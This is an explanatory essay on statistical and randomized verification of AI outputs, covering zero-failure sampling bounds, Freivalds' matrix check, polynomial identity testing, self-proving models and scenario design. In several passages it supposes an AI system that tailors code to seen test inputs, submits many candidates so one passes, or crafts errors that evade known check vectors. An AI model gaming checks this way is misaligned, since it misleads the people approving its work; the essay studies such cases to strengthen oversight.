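# Replacing "for every input" with random sampling when approving AI outputs

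## What a clean random sample says about "every input"

People often accept an AI system's work because of a universal claim, meaning a claim that a property holds for every member of a set. For example, they accept a program because it gives the right answer on every input, or a plan because it works in every circumstance. These sets are nearly always too large to check in full, so approvers test a random sample and settle for a statistical claim about how often the property fails. Surgeons, drug regulators and software engineers reasoned this way long before AI systems wrote code. The mathematics is short, but people often misread the result, mostly by concluding that the property holds for every input when the calculation only supports "nearly every, for inputs like these".

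Take a small case. A programmer asks an AI system for a function that sorts lists of 20 whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits. The output on a list x is right if it holds the same numbers as x, each as often as in x, in ascending order. A computer can check that for one list in well under a millisecond. The programmer would like to rely on this:

*For every x, the output on x is right.*

There are 2^640 such lists, a number with 193 digits. Nobody will try them all.

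### Quantifiers and witnesses

Logicians call "for every" a universal quantifier and "there is" an existential quantifier. Denying that the output is right for every list means claiming that there is a list on which it is wrong. Suppose the AI-written function drops repeated values, so that a list with two 3s comes back with a single 3 and 19 numbers instead of 20. That one list is enough to disprove the universal claim, and anyone can check it by running the function. The list is a witness, a short object that lets a checker quickly confirm a claim, in this case that there is a failure.

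Passing lists do much less for the universal claim. After a million passes, 2^640 minus a million lists remain untested, and the function could do anything on them. A proof from the code would settle the question, and an engineer may well manage one for something as short as a sort. A proof is much less likely for large AI systems. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, describes worst-case guarantees from formal verification as strong but hard to get, because the tools scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. It says probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events.

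Some claims stack quantifiers, such as "For every set of parcels there is a route that the van can finish in eight hours", which has a "there is" inside a "for every". Quantifier depth is the number of alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", so this claim has depth two. Two universal quantifiers in a row, as in "for every list and every computer", count as one block. At depth two, a counterexample is no longer a short witness, because a set of parcels refutes the van claim only if no route works, which is itself a universal claim over all routes. Claims about winning strategies in games are deeper still, because a winning strategy needs a good move for every reply to every earlier move. The sorting claim has depth one, the easiest case for sampling, with a single "for every" in front of a condition that a computer can check.

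### The zero-failure bound

To sample, the approver first needs a test distribution, D, which sets how likely each input is to be drawn. The true failure rate, p, is the unknown probability that an input drawn from D breaks the property. The approver will accept a failure rate of at most ε.

The approver draws n inputs from D independently and approves the function only if all of them pass. Each draw passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is larger than ε, that is less than (1 − ε)^n. And since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε),

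(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn).

The right-hand side is at most δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. With that many tests, a function whose failure rate exceeds ε passes them all with probability at most δ. The confidence is 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.9957/0.001, or 2,996 tests after rounding up. Solving (0.999)^n ≤ 0.05 directly gives 2,995, so that many clean tests are enough to claim, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a thousand.

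Lowering the tolerated failure rate ε can require far more tests than raising the confidence. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of tests to 4,603, and 99.9999% needs only 13,809. At 95% confidence, a failure rate of one in a million requires about 3 million tests. The number of tests grows only logarithmically as the gap between the confidence and 100% shrinks, but it grows tenfold each time ε falls by a factor of ten.

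Because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who asked whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can rule out a rate above 1%, but very little below that. Drug safety uses the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can assign an unseen side effect a higher frequency than it really has. This happens when people read the upper limit as an estimate.

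The rule also often rejects good functions. A function that fails on 1 input in 2,000, half the permitted rate, passes all 2,995 tests only about 22% of the time. Allowing one failure in the sample while keeping the same limit requires about 4,740 tests.

A statement of this kind, that with confidence 1 − δ the failure rate under D is at most ε, goes by the name of a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The idea comes from the computer scientist Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, who asked of a learning procedure that with probability at least 1 − 1/h it produce a program that misses at most a 1/h share of the examples, whatever distribution nature draws them from. (He used one parameter for both tolerances and remarked that two would be more precise.)

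### What the 95% refers to

The 95% confidence describes the sampling procedure, not any single sample. If the approver repeatedly sampled a function with a failure rate above ε, at most 5% of the samples would be clean. The blog Decision Science News illustrated this by simulating repeated samples with true defect rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. At the 95% level, about 95% of the upper bounds should lie above the true rate, and the rest are wrong because they fall below it.

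The chance that this particular function meets the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it depends on what sort of functions are submitted for approval. Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 functions, of which 10 are perfect and 990 have a failure rate just above 0.001. The 10 perfect ones pass, and so do roughly 50 of the others. About five in six of the approved functions are then over the limit, even though the procedure rejected about 95% of the functions over the limit, as designed. If the proportions were reversed, nearly every approved function would be perfect, but the samples that led to approval would look just as clean.

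To get a probability for the particular function being tested, the approver needs a prior, which is a distribution over the failure rates that seemed plausible before the tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare the rule of three with Bayesian answers in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, and warn that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice. For example, after 2,995 clean tests, a prior that spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 gives a 95% upper limit of 0.0010, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 0.00064. Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever real information is available, and warn that deliberately cautious limits can backfire when used in a later decision.

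Under either of those priors, the probability that the function is right on every input stays at zero, because both assign probability zero to a failure rate of exactly 0. The approver has to assign a positive probability to that rate directly, say 50%. If the other 50% is spread evenly over all failure rates, 2,995 clean tests raise the probability that the function is always right from 50% to 99.97%. If instead the approver thinks that a faulty function from this AI system would fail on about one input in a million, the same tests raise it to only 50.1%. I find the second assumption more natural for code from a competent programmer, human or AI, since gross mistakes are usually fixed before anyone asks for approval.

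*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* gives Bayesian formulas for software. They combine the clean test results with the input distribution and the prior assumptions, so an engineer can revise the estimated failure probability when one of those assumptions changes.

### One bad input among N

Suppose the function is wrong on exactly one of N possible inputs, and D makes all N equally likely. The chance that n draws include the bad input is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^n, which is close to n/N when n is much smaller than N. If the approver never draws the same input twice, the chance is exactly n/N.

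If the sorting problem is reduced to lists of four 8-bit numbers, there are 2^32 possible lists, or about 4.3 billion. If only one of them is bad, 2,995 random tests have about a one in 1.4 million chance of catching it. To catch it with 95% probability, the approver must test 95% of the lists, or draw about three times as many samples as there are lists if repeats can occur. It is simpler to test every list. A computer can do that for 4.3 billion short lists but not for the original 2^640, and no cleverer choice of random inputs helps if the bad list could be anywhere.

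Knowing how failures cluster does help. Valiant illustrates this with an urn of marbles. If every marble is a different type, a small sample reveals little about the rest. But if there are only S types, then after 2h(S + ln h) draws, the probability is above 1 − 1/h that less than 1/h of the marbles belong to types not yet drawn. For 10 types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. A tester who knows that a function treats all lists of one type alike can use this result, but they have to learn that by reading the code, and the sample can still miss a rare type.

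The software-testing researcher Hamlet developed a theory that gives the number of test points needed to guarantee correctness itself with a given probability, without assumptions about the likelihood of faults or about future use. But the calculation with one bad input shows that if the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and the fault may affect any single input, tests alone cannot support that guarantee. Any such theory must therefore rely on some further assumption about programs and their faults.

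### What a small failure rate costs on the road

Driverless cars show how quickly the number of tests needed can become impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive without a death to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a draw and a death is a failure, ε is 1.09 × 10^(−8), and the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

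That figure assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Demonstrating a 20% improvement over human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, and the test would detect a real improvement of that size only half the time. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote.

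Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total through March was more than 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the company is adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. The total is close to the 275 million, but the two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths and Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it drives.

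For more common harms, the evidence is already substantial. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, or 55 fewer crashes. The benchmark rate for these crashes is 0.21 per million miles, about twenty times the national death rate per mile, so the zero-failure bound requires only about 14 million miles.

Waymo collected these miles in service, with passengers aboard. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that it might be impossible to gauge the safety of such cars accurately until a great many of them were on the roads. An approver who wants the evidence before release has no comparable miles to draw on.

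### Three conditions

The derivation of the bound relied on three conditions, and each is easy to break without noticing.

The tested object must be fixed before the draw. If the AI system has seen the 2,995 test lists, it can write a function that handles those lists and no others. Selecting from many functions also makes the test unreliable. If the system submits 100 functions, each with a failure rate just above ε, and each is tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. An engineer who uses the sample to design something, as control engineers do with sampled disturbances, needs a different bound. Waymo's total has a related weakness because it pools miles from many software releases, and the newest release has far fewer miles of its own. The company says that splitting the data would reduce statistical power, and it assesses each new release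 by other methods.

The draws must be independent. Suppose a tester builds the 2,995 lists from 30 templates by changing a few numbers in each, and the function treats all lists from one template alike. Then the tester has effectively made only 30 draws, and the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 10%.

The PAC guarantee applies only if the inputs in use follow D, the distribution the tests were sampled from. If D fills each list with 20 random 32-bit numbers, a list contains a repeat with a probability of about 4 in 100 million, so all 2,995 tests together have about one chance in 7,500 of exposing the function that drops repeated values. The guarantee is still true, because the function almost never fails under D. But if a hospital uses the function to sort the ages of 20 patients, it fails whenever two patients are the same age.

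A mild mismatch does limited harm. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as under D, the failure rate in use is at most cε. In the hospital example, there are at most 2^140 lists of 20 ages below 128, so some list has a probability of at least 2^(−140) in use, against 2^(−640) under D. That makes c at least 2^500, and the bound is worthless. *Science of Safe AI* counts this among the main weaknesses of statistical guarantees, which rest on assumptions about input distributions that may not hold in practice and are brittle when the distribution shifts. Waymo's data come from surface streets in cities without appreciable snowfall, so they are poor evidence about a blizzard in Minneapolis. The mismatch is worst when an adversary, a person or process that gains from a failure, chooses the input, because the adversary needs only one failing input and can use it every time.

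### Random inputs and random checkers

In all these cases, the randomness came from the choice of inputs. A list that breaks the sorting function breaks it on every run, so a low failure rate under D doesn't help a user who has that list.

The checker can also be random, tossing coins to decide how to examine the output for a fixed input, even one picked by an enemy. If it misses a wrong output with probability at most 1/2 on every input, then twenty runs with fresh coins all miss it with probability at most 2^(−20), about one in a million. This probability is over the coins alone, so the guarantee holds for every input and doesn't depend on D. The enemy must not be able to predict the coins, and the user has to run the checker on each output that matters, because a pass is evidence about that output only. Matrix multiplication has enough structure for a checker of this kind that is also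 much faster than redoing the work, but few problems do.

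## Checking a matrix product with random vectors

Suppose an approver sends two n × n matrices, A and B, to an AI system or a rented server, and gets back a matrix C with the claim that C = AB. This is a universal claim about the entries of C:

*For every row i and every column j, C_ij = A_i1·B_1j + A_i2·B_2j + … + A_in·B_nj.*

The approver can use random sampling to check whether C equals AB, with little chance of error, without redoing the multiplication. This works for any A, B and C, even if whoever sent C is trying to cheat. However, the obvious approach of sampling the entries of C hardly helps.

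### Sampling entries

The approver picks an entry of C at random, recomputes it from A and B, and compares the two values. This takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or about 2n operations. If only one entry of C is wrong, each draw finds it with probability 1/n², which is the one-bad-input calculation with N = n².

For n = 1,000, finding the bad entry with 95% probability takes about 3 million draws, or 6 billion operations. Multiplying A by B with the schoolbook method takes only 2 billion.

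### Freivalds' check

The Latvian computer scientist Freivalds published a much better check in 1977. The lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525* describe it as among the first published uses of randomness in algorithms. The approver tosses a coin for each of n positions and writes the results as a vector r of 0s and 1s. The approver then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the resulting vector, and compares the result, A(Br), with Cr. The two are always equal when C = AB, so if they differ, C is wrong.

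The check is fast because it computes A(Br), which takes two products of a matrix with a vector, instead of (AB)r, which requires computing AB first. Computing Cr brings the total to three products (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*), each taking about 2n² operations. For n = 1,000, one round of the check takes about 6 million operations, while multiplying A by B takes about 2 billion. Twenty rounds take 120 million, still about 17 times fewer than the multiplication, and for n = 10,000 they take about 167 times fewer. The fastest known method of multiplying matrices needs only on the order of n^2.37 steps, but such algorithms are very involved and hide large constants, according to slides from the University of Edinburgh.

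For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 in place of the 50. For r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. The check also catches it for r = (1, 1), where the results are (41, 93) and (41, 94). For (1, 0) and (0, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by 0, so C passes. Two of the four possible vectors therefore expose the error.

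At least half of them always do. Let E = AB − C, the matrix of errors, and suppose that C is wrong, so that some entry E_ij is not zero. The check misses the error only if Er = 0, which requires the i-th entry of Er to be zero. That entry is

E_ij·r_j + s,

where s collects the terms from all the other coins. Toss those other coins first, so that s is fixed. The last coin then makes the entry either s or s + E_ij. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the last coin avoids it with probability at least 1/2.

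The argument assumes only that C is wrong, so the bound holds for every wrong product. As in the previous section, 20 rounds with fresh coin flips reduce the chance of a miss to at most 2^(−20). A single wrong entry is among the hardest errors to catch, because a round misses it exactly when its coin comes up 0. Errors scattered over many rows and columns are usually easier to catch. If E has rank k, meaning that k of its rows are linearly independent, one round misses with probability at most 2^(−k).

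### Why one flaw shows up in half the tests

Freivalds' check replaces the claim about entries with an equivalent one:

*For every 0/1 vector r, A(Br) = Cr.*

For n = 1,000, this trade replaces a million entry tests with 2^1000 vector tests, but it makes errors much easier to find by random sampling. A single wrong entry makes only one of the entry tests fail, but it makes half of the vector tests fail, because each vector test adds up a selection of the entries in every row and any given entry is included in half of the tests. If several entries are wrong, their errors can't cancel in more than half of the tests.

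The share of vectors that expose an error is therefore either 0 or at least 1/2, which theorists call a gap. The sorting function had no gap, so clean tests could not rule out a small failure rate. With a matrix product, an approver who rules out a share of 1/2 or more has also ruled out an incorrect product.

The confidence still describes the procedure, but the prior matters far less. Suppose only one in 1,000 submitted products is right. If a particular product passes 20 rounds, the probability that it is right is still 99.9%.

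Nobody has found an equally fast check that uses no randomness. *A probabilistic algorithm for verifying matrix products using O(n^2) time* (1993) uses far fewer random bits by drawing the vector from a set of fewer than 4n instead of all 2^n. Trying every vector in that smaller set could take longer than multiplying the matrices, so the approver still has to pick at random. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, call removing even part of the randomness a longstanding challenge, and give algorithms for the case where C is wrong in only a few entries.

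### Polynomials

Similarly, a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere can't be zero very often. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma considers a nonzero polynomial of total degree d in any number of variables. If each variable's value is drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, the polynomial equals zero with probability at most d/|S|.

With one variable, the lemma holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With more variables, we can write the polynomial in powers of the first variable, where k is the highest power. The coefficient of that power is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, so by the lemma for one fewer variable, it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If the coefficient is nonzero, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in the first variable, which is zero with probability at most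 k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|. Freivalds' bound is the case where d = 1 and S = {0, 1}, since each entry of Er is a polynomial of degree 1 in the coins.

Drawing the random entries from a larger set makes the check stronger. If the matrix entries are numbers modulo a prime p, the approver can draw a single random number r below p and use the vector (1, r, r², …, r^(n−1)). The blog post *Freivalds' Algorithm* (2024) does this with p larger than n². If a row of C is wrong, its error gives a nonzero polynomial in r with at most n − 1 roots, so one round of the check misses it with probability below 1/n.

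An approver can also use the lemma to check algebra. Suppose an AI system claims to have simplified a product of 20 brackets, each a sum of 10 variables with various coefficients. The product can have about 10 million different terms when multiplied out. Instead of expanding it, the approver can pick a random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 for each variable, put the same numbers into both formulas, and compare the results. If the formulas differ and neither has degree above 20, the results match with probability at most 20 in a million.

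Program testing was one of the first intended uses. DeMillo and Lipton published their version of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma in *A probabilistic remark on algebraic program testing* (1978), a year before Schwartz and Zippel both presented theirs at a single conference. In his blog post *the curious history of the schwartz zippel lemma* (2009), Lipton recalls that Zippel came to the problem through functioning symbolic-algebra systems and gave timings for a real implementation.

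However, the approver has to know that the program computes a low-degree polynomial. A program that is wrong only on the input 12,345 does not compute one, and random inputs will almost never reveal the error.

### Repairing a program that is right on most inputs

*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) showed how to test a program for algebraic structure and then use that structure to repair its answers. Suppose a program P should read 64 bits and report whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, as a simple checksum does. Let x ⊕ y be the string that has a 1 only where x and y differ. The correct function f is linear, which here means that f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for every x and y.

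To test for linearity, the approver draws x and y at random and checks whether P(x ⊕ y) = P(x) ⊕ P(y). Each test takes three calls to the program, and the approver doesn't need to know the right answers. For functions of this kind, if P differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of the inputs, each test fails with probability at least ε. So if 300 tests all pass, the approver can have 95% confidence that P agrees with some linear function on more than 99% of inputs.

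The linear function might be the wrong one, since a program that always returns 0 also passes every test. A linear function is determined by its values on the 64 strings that contain a single 1, so the approver can check those values against the specification. P might be wrong on those strings, so the approver should correct its answers on them before comparing.

To repair the answer on an input x, the approver draws a random string r, calls the program on x ⊕ r and on r, and combines the two answers:

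f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r).

Taken separately, r and x ⊕ r are uniformly random, whatever x is. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each call is wrong with probability 1%, and the combined answer is wrong with probability at most 2%. Repeating this with 11 fresh values of r and taking the majority answer brings the error below 3 in 100 million. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) states the general result with a parameter β, where both the tester and the corrector are accurate with probability 1 − β.

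The 3 in 100 million figure applies to every x, even one on which P always fails, because the user never sends that x to P. Researchers have since used this idea against planted triggers.

The property behind the repair goes by the name of random self-reducibility: the answer on any input follows from answers on inputs that are each uniformly random. Matrix multiplication over a finite field has it too. Split A into a random matrix A₁ and the remainder A₂ = A − A₁, and split B in the same way. Then

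AB = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂B₂,

and each of the four products involves a uniformly random pair of matrices. A multiplier that fails on 1% of random pairs therefore gets any given product wrong at most 4% of the time. The user can run Freivalds' check on the sum and draw a new split if it fails.

Most tasks people give AI systems don't split up this way. For example, nobody knows how to compute the right summary of one contract from summaries of several random contracts.

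### Fresh coins

Freivalds' bound assumes that C is fixed before the approver picks r at random. A cheat who knows r in advance can add any nonzero error matrix E with Er = 0 to the correct product and still pass the check. In the 2 × 2 example, if the cheat knows that r will be (1, 1), they can change the first row of the product from (19, 22) to (20, 21). The row still sums to 41, so A(Br) and Cr agree and the wrong matrix always passes.

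Twenty rounds don't help if the cheat knows all 20 vectors. For n = 1,000, each row of the error matrix has 1,000 entries but has to satisfy only 20 linear equations, so the errors that pass form a space of at least 980 dimensions. An approver is exposed to this if they test every submission with the same saved vectors and the vectors leak, or if their random-number generator always starts from the same seed.

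*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, distinguishes public-coin protocols, in which the checker reveals its random choices, from private-coin protocols, in which it keeps them hidden. In Freivalds' check, the approver can publish the random vector r as soon as C arrives, because the sender can no longer change C. The approver must draw a new r for the next product.

Sometimes the approver can't send a challenge after receiving C, for example when many people will check the same file later. Cryptographers often handle this by deriving the coins from a hash of the data, which is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. Changing C changes the coins, so the cheat can't choose C to fit a known r. But the cheat can try many wrong matrices in private and submit one that passes. With 20 rounds, about a million attempts should be enough to find one. With 128 rounds the search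 is infeasible, and for n = 1,000 the check still takes less than half as long as the multiplication. The guarantee covers only cheats with limited computing power, which is why *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) calls the resulting certificates heuristics that depend on computational hardness.

### Rounding

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually round the entries of large matrices, and the rounding errors depend on the order of operations. A(Br) and Cr can therefore differ slightly even if the sender computed C honestly, so the approver has to allow differences up to some tolerance τ.

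This tolerance weakens the bound. The last coin flip still makes the relevant entry of Er either s or s + E_ij. If E_ij is larger than 2τ in absolute value, these can't both lie within τ of zero, so the check catches the error at least half the time, apart from rounding in the check itself. The bound doesn't cover smaller errors, and a cheat can put one in every row. The low-precision number formats common in AI make this worse, because honestly computed results vary more, so τ has to be larger.

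In *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, Mascagni, Ji and Li replace the coin flips with normally distributed random numbers. In exact arithmetic, a single such vector detects any error with probability 1, because the vectors with Er = 0 form a set of probability zero. On a real computer, the approver still needs a tolerance for rounding error, and small errors can go undetected. Using whole numbers or arithmetic modulo a prime avoids this problem.

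### Models that prove their answers

Freivalds' check needs no help from the system that produced the answer. For many other problems, a fast check exists only if that system also helps to prove the answer. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover does this by answering questions from a weaker verifier. In 1992 the cryptographer Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That includes claims with long alternating chains of "for every" and "there is", although the prover may need an enormous amount of computing time.

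*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training AI models to be such provers. The verifier is an ordinary program that a person has written and analysed. It must be sound, meaning that for every input x, wrong answer y and possible prover, it accepts y with probability at most s. A model is β-self-proving if, for an input x drawn from a distribution μ, it gets the verifier to accept its answer with probability at least β. Such a model must be right with probability at least β − s.

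β is an average over inputs, which a tester estimates by sampling. If the users' inputs are distributed differently from μ, the model may fail to prove many of its answers. But s holds for each input, so a wrong answer is still no more likely to pass.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies two whole numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both inputs. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so none can be larger. This verifier uses no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer, so s = 0.

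They trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback lets the model write its own proofs and updates it only on those that pass, so it has to start from a model that already succeeds some of the time. Annotated transcript learning adds intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the proofs that the model imitates. The results come from 1,000 pairs held out of training:

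| Training method | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected about 40% of the answers, and nearly all of those were right. The model was much better at finding the divisor than at proving it. With annotations, only about 4% failed, roughly a third of them because the answer was wrong. The models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the annotations showed, so they weren't just copying the steps. The one run with verifier feedback took more than a month on a single graphics processor, while the runs that compared different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each.

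A greatest common divisor is easy to compute without a neural network, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to prove its answers. Each new skill needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. By then, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was already common for training language models, and Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their verifier feedback. But much of that training rewards the model for matching a stored answer. A user with a new question has no stored answer to compare with and gets no proof.

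Others have tried to do without the handwritten verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) bounds how often a learned verifier rejects valid reasoning, but only on average over the distribution that supplied the examples. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf language model as the verifier. Its verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in experiments, but the paper doesn't claim formal soundness. Extra rounds of checking may not help much, because a language model can miss the same kind of error every time.

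*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies human reviewers who may make mistakes when checking a model's answer, whereas earlier work assumed an ideal reviewer and independent rounds. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) considers a long legal contract in which human judgment decides whether each passage is correct. The classical protocols turn the whole computation into polynomials, but nobody can write a lawyer's judgment as a polynomial. The paper therefore examines whether a single prover can convince a verifier when part of the computation is an oracle, a procedure that both can query but neither can inspect.

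## Designing a controller against sampled disturbances

Engineers often draw random disturbances first and then design a controller to handle them. The controller passes every sampled case by construction, so passing is weaker evidence than it is for the sorting function and the matrix product, which existed before anyone drew the random tests. The engineer therefore needs more samples for the same guarantee.

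Suppose an engineer has to set a greenhouse heater for the next ten hours. The plan θ is a list of ten numbers, one heat output per hour, and the engineer wants to burn as little gas as possible while keeping the air at 5 °C or above. The disturbance w is the weather over those ten hours. Let f(θ, w) be the largest shortfall below 5 °C, so that the plan works when f(θ, w) ≤ 0. The claim is:

*There is a plan θ such that, for every w, f(θ, w) ≤ 0.*

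This claim has quantifier depth two. Naming a plan settles the "there is", but the approver must still check that the plan works in all possible weather. *Distributed Algorithms for Robust Convex Optimization via the Scenario Approach* (You, Tempo and Xie, 2016) notes that finding the best worst-case design can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Worst-case designs also tend to be overcautious.

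In the 2000s, the control theorists Calafiore, Campi and Garatti developed an alternative called the scenario approach. The engineer draws N disturbances independently from a distribution D, then has a computer find the cheapest θ, which only has to work for those N. Control engineers call a design's failure rate under D its violation probability, V(θ).

### Counting the scenarios that matter

The main theorem requires f to be convex in θ. In particular, if two plans both work in some weather, any mixture of them must work in that weather too. This is true of the greenhouse if each unit of heat always raises the temperature by the same amount. The theorem also assumes that every sample has exactly one cheapest plan, θ*. With d design parameters, the probability over the draw of the N scenarios satisfies

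P(V(θ*) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N scenarios. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, points out that the bound holds for every distribution D and that d is the only feature of the problem in it. For some problems it is an equality, so nobody can improve it without knowing more about the problem.

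With one parameter, the sum is (1 − ε)^N, the same as for a design fixed in advance. For example, an engineer might build a flood wall as high as the highest of N sampled floods. The wall is too low (V > ε) only if all N draws missed the worst ε share of floods. With more parameters, the optimiser has more ways to fit the sample.

The number d matters because a convex problem has at most d support constraints, however large N is. A scenario is a support constraint if deleting it would allow a plan with a lower objective value. With two parameters, for instance, the optimal point typically lies at a corner where two constraints meet, and deleting any other constraint doesn't move it.

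A weaker result has a short proof. Suppose we draw N + 1 scenarios, set one aside at random, and design against the other N. The scenario set aside can break the design only if it is a support constraint of the full problem with N + 1 scenarios. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are support constraints, so the violation probability is at most d/(N + 1) on average. The binomial sum also limits how often an unlucky sample leads to a much worse design.

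### The price of choosing after the draw

Engineers often use a simpler sufficient size,

N = (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where β is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, like δ for the sorting function. For the greenhouse, take d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10^(−6). The formula gives 4,764 scenarios, against 1,382 from the zero-failure bound for a plan fixed beforehand.

Part of that difference arises because the formula gives a larger N than necessary. Calafiore replaces d with d − 1 and recommends searching for the smallest N that satisfies the binomial-sum condition. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) reduces the factor 2 to about 1.58.

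| Rule | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Plan fixed beforehand, exact | 1,375 |
| Plan chosen after the draw, (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 4,764 |
| Calafiore's version, with d − 1 | 4,564 |
| Alamo and colleagues' version, with factor 1.58 | 3,610 |
| Smallest N that satisfies the binomial sum | 3,260 |

Choosing the plan after seeing the sample therefore requires at most 1,885 extra scenarios. With 1,000 parameters, the simple formula gives about 203,000 scenarios, each of which is a constraint the optimiser must handle.

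Calafiore's remedy is to design against a smaller sample, test the design on fresh draws, and start again if the design fails. With about 1,050 scenarios, the greenhouse engineer has at least a 60% chance of getting a plan with V ≤ 0.01. If the test never made mistakes, the engineer would need at most 1.67 rounds on average, and would finish within 23 rounds with probability above 1 − 10^(−9).

A real test also uses a random sample, so it sometimes passes a bad plan. Alamo and colleagues require fresh draws and a stricter test in each round, so that the chances of a wrong approval across all rounds add up to at most δ. In one such schedule, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^(−6), the engineer needs 1,432 draws without a failure to approve a plan in the first round and 1,892 in the tenth.

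Requiring a test with no failures can also rule out acceptable designs. In an example from Alamo and colleagues, the specification allows failure on up to 10% of draws, and the best possible design fails on 7.4%. By their bound, a routine that allows no failures has only about a 2% chance of approving any design in a million rounds. They therefore let the number of permitted failures grow with the number of rounds.

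### Any finite list of candidates

Without convexity, an engineer can still get a guarantee by counting the possible designs. Let H be a finite set of candidates, fixed before the draw. A candidate with V > ε passes all n draws with probability at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is called the union bound. The chance that any bad candidate in H passes is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εn), where |H| is the number of candidates. This is at most δ once

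n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

If the engineer allows 100 settings for each of ten parameters, H has 10^20 members. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^(−6), a sample of 5,987 draws is enough, only about four times as many as for a single plan.

The union bound also shows how many tests are enough in the earlier example of the 100 faulty sorting functions. If each function gets 7,601 tests instead of 2,995, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%.

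Unlike the convex theorem, this bound covers every candidate that passes, regardless of how it was found. It even covers a program that an AI system rewrote until it passed the tests, provided H includes every program the system could have submitted.

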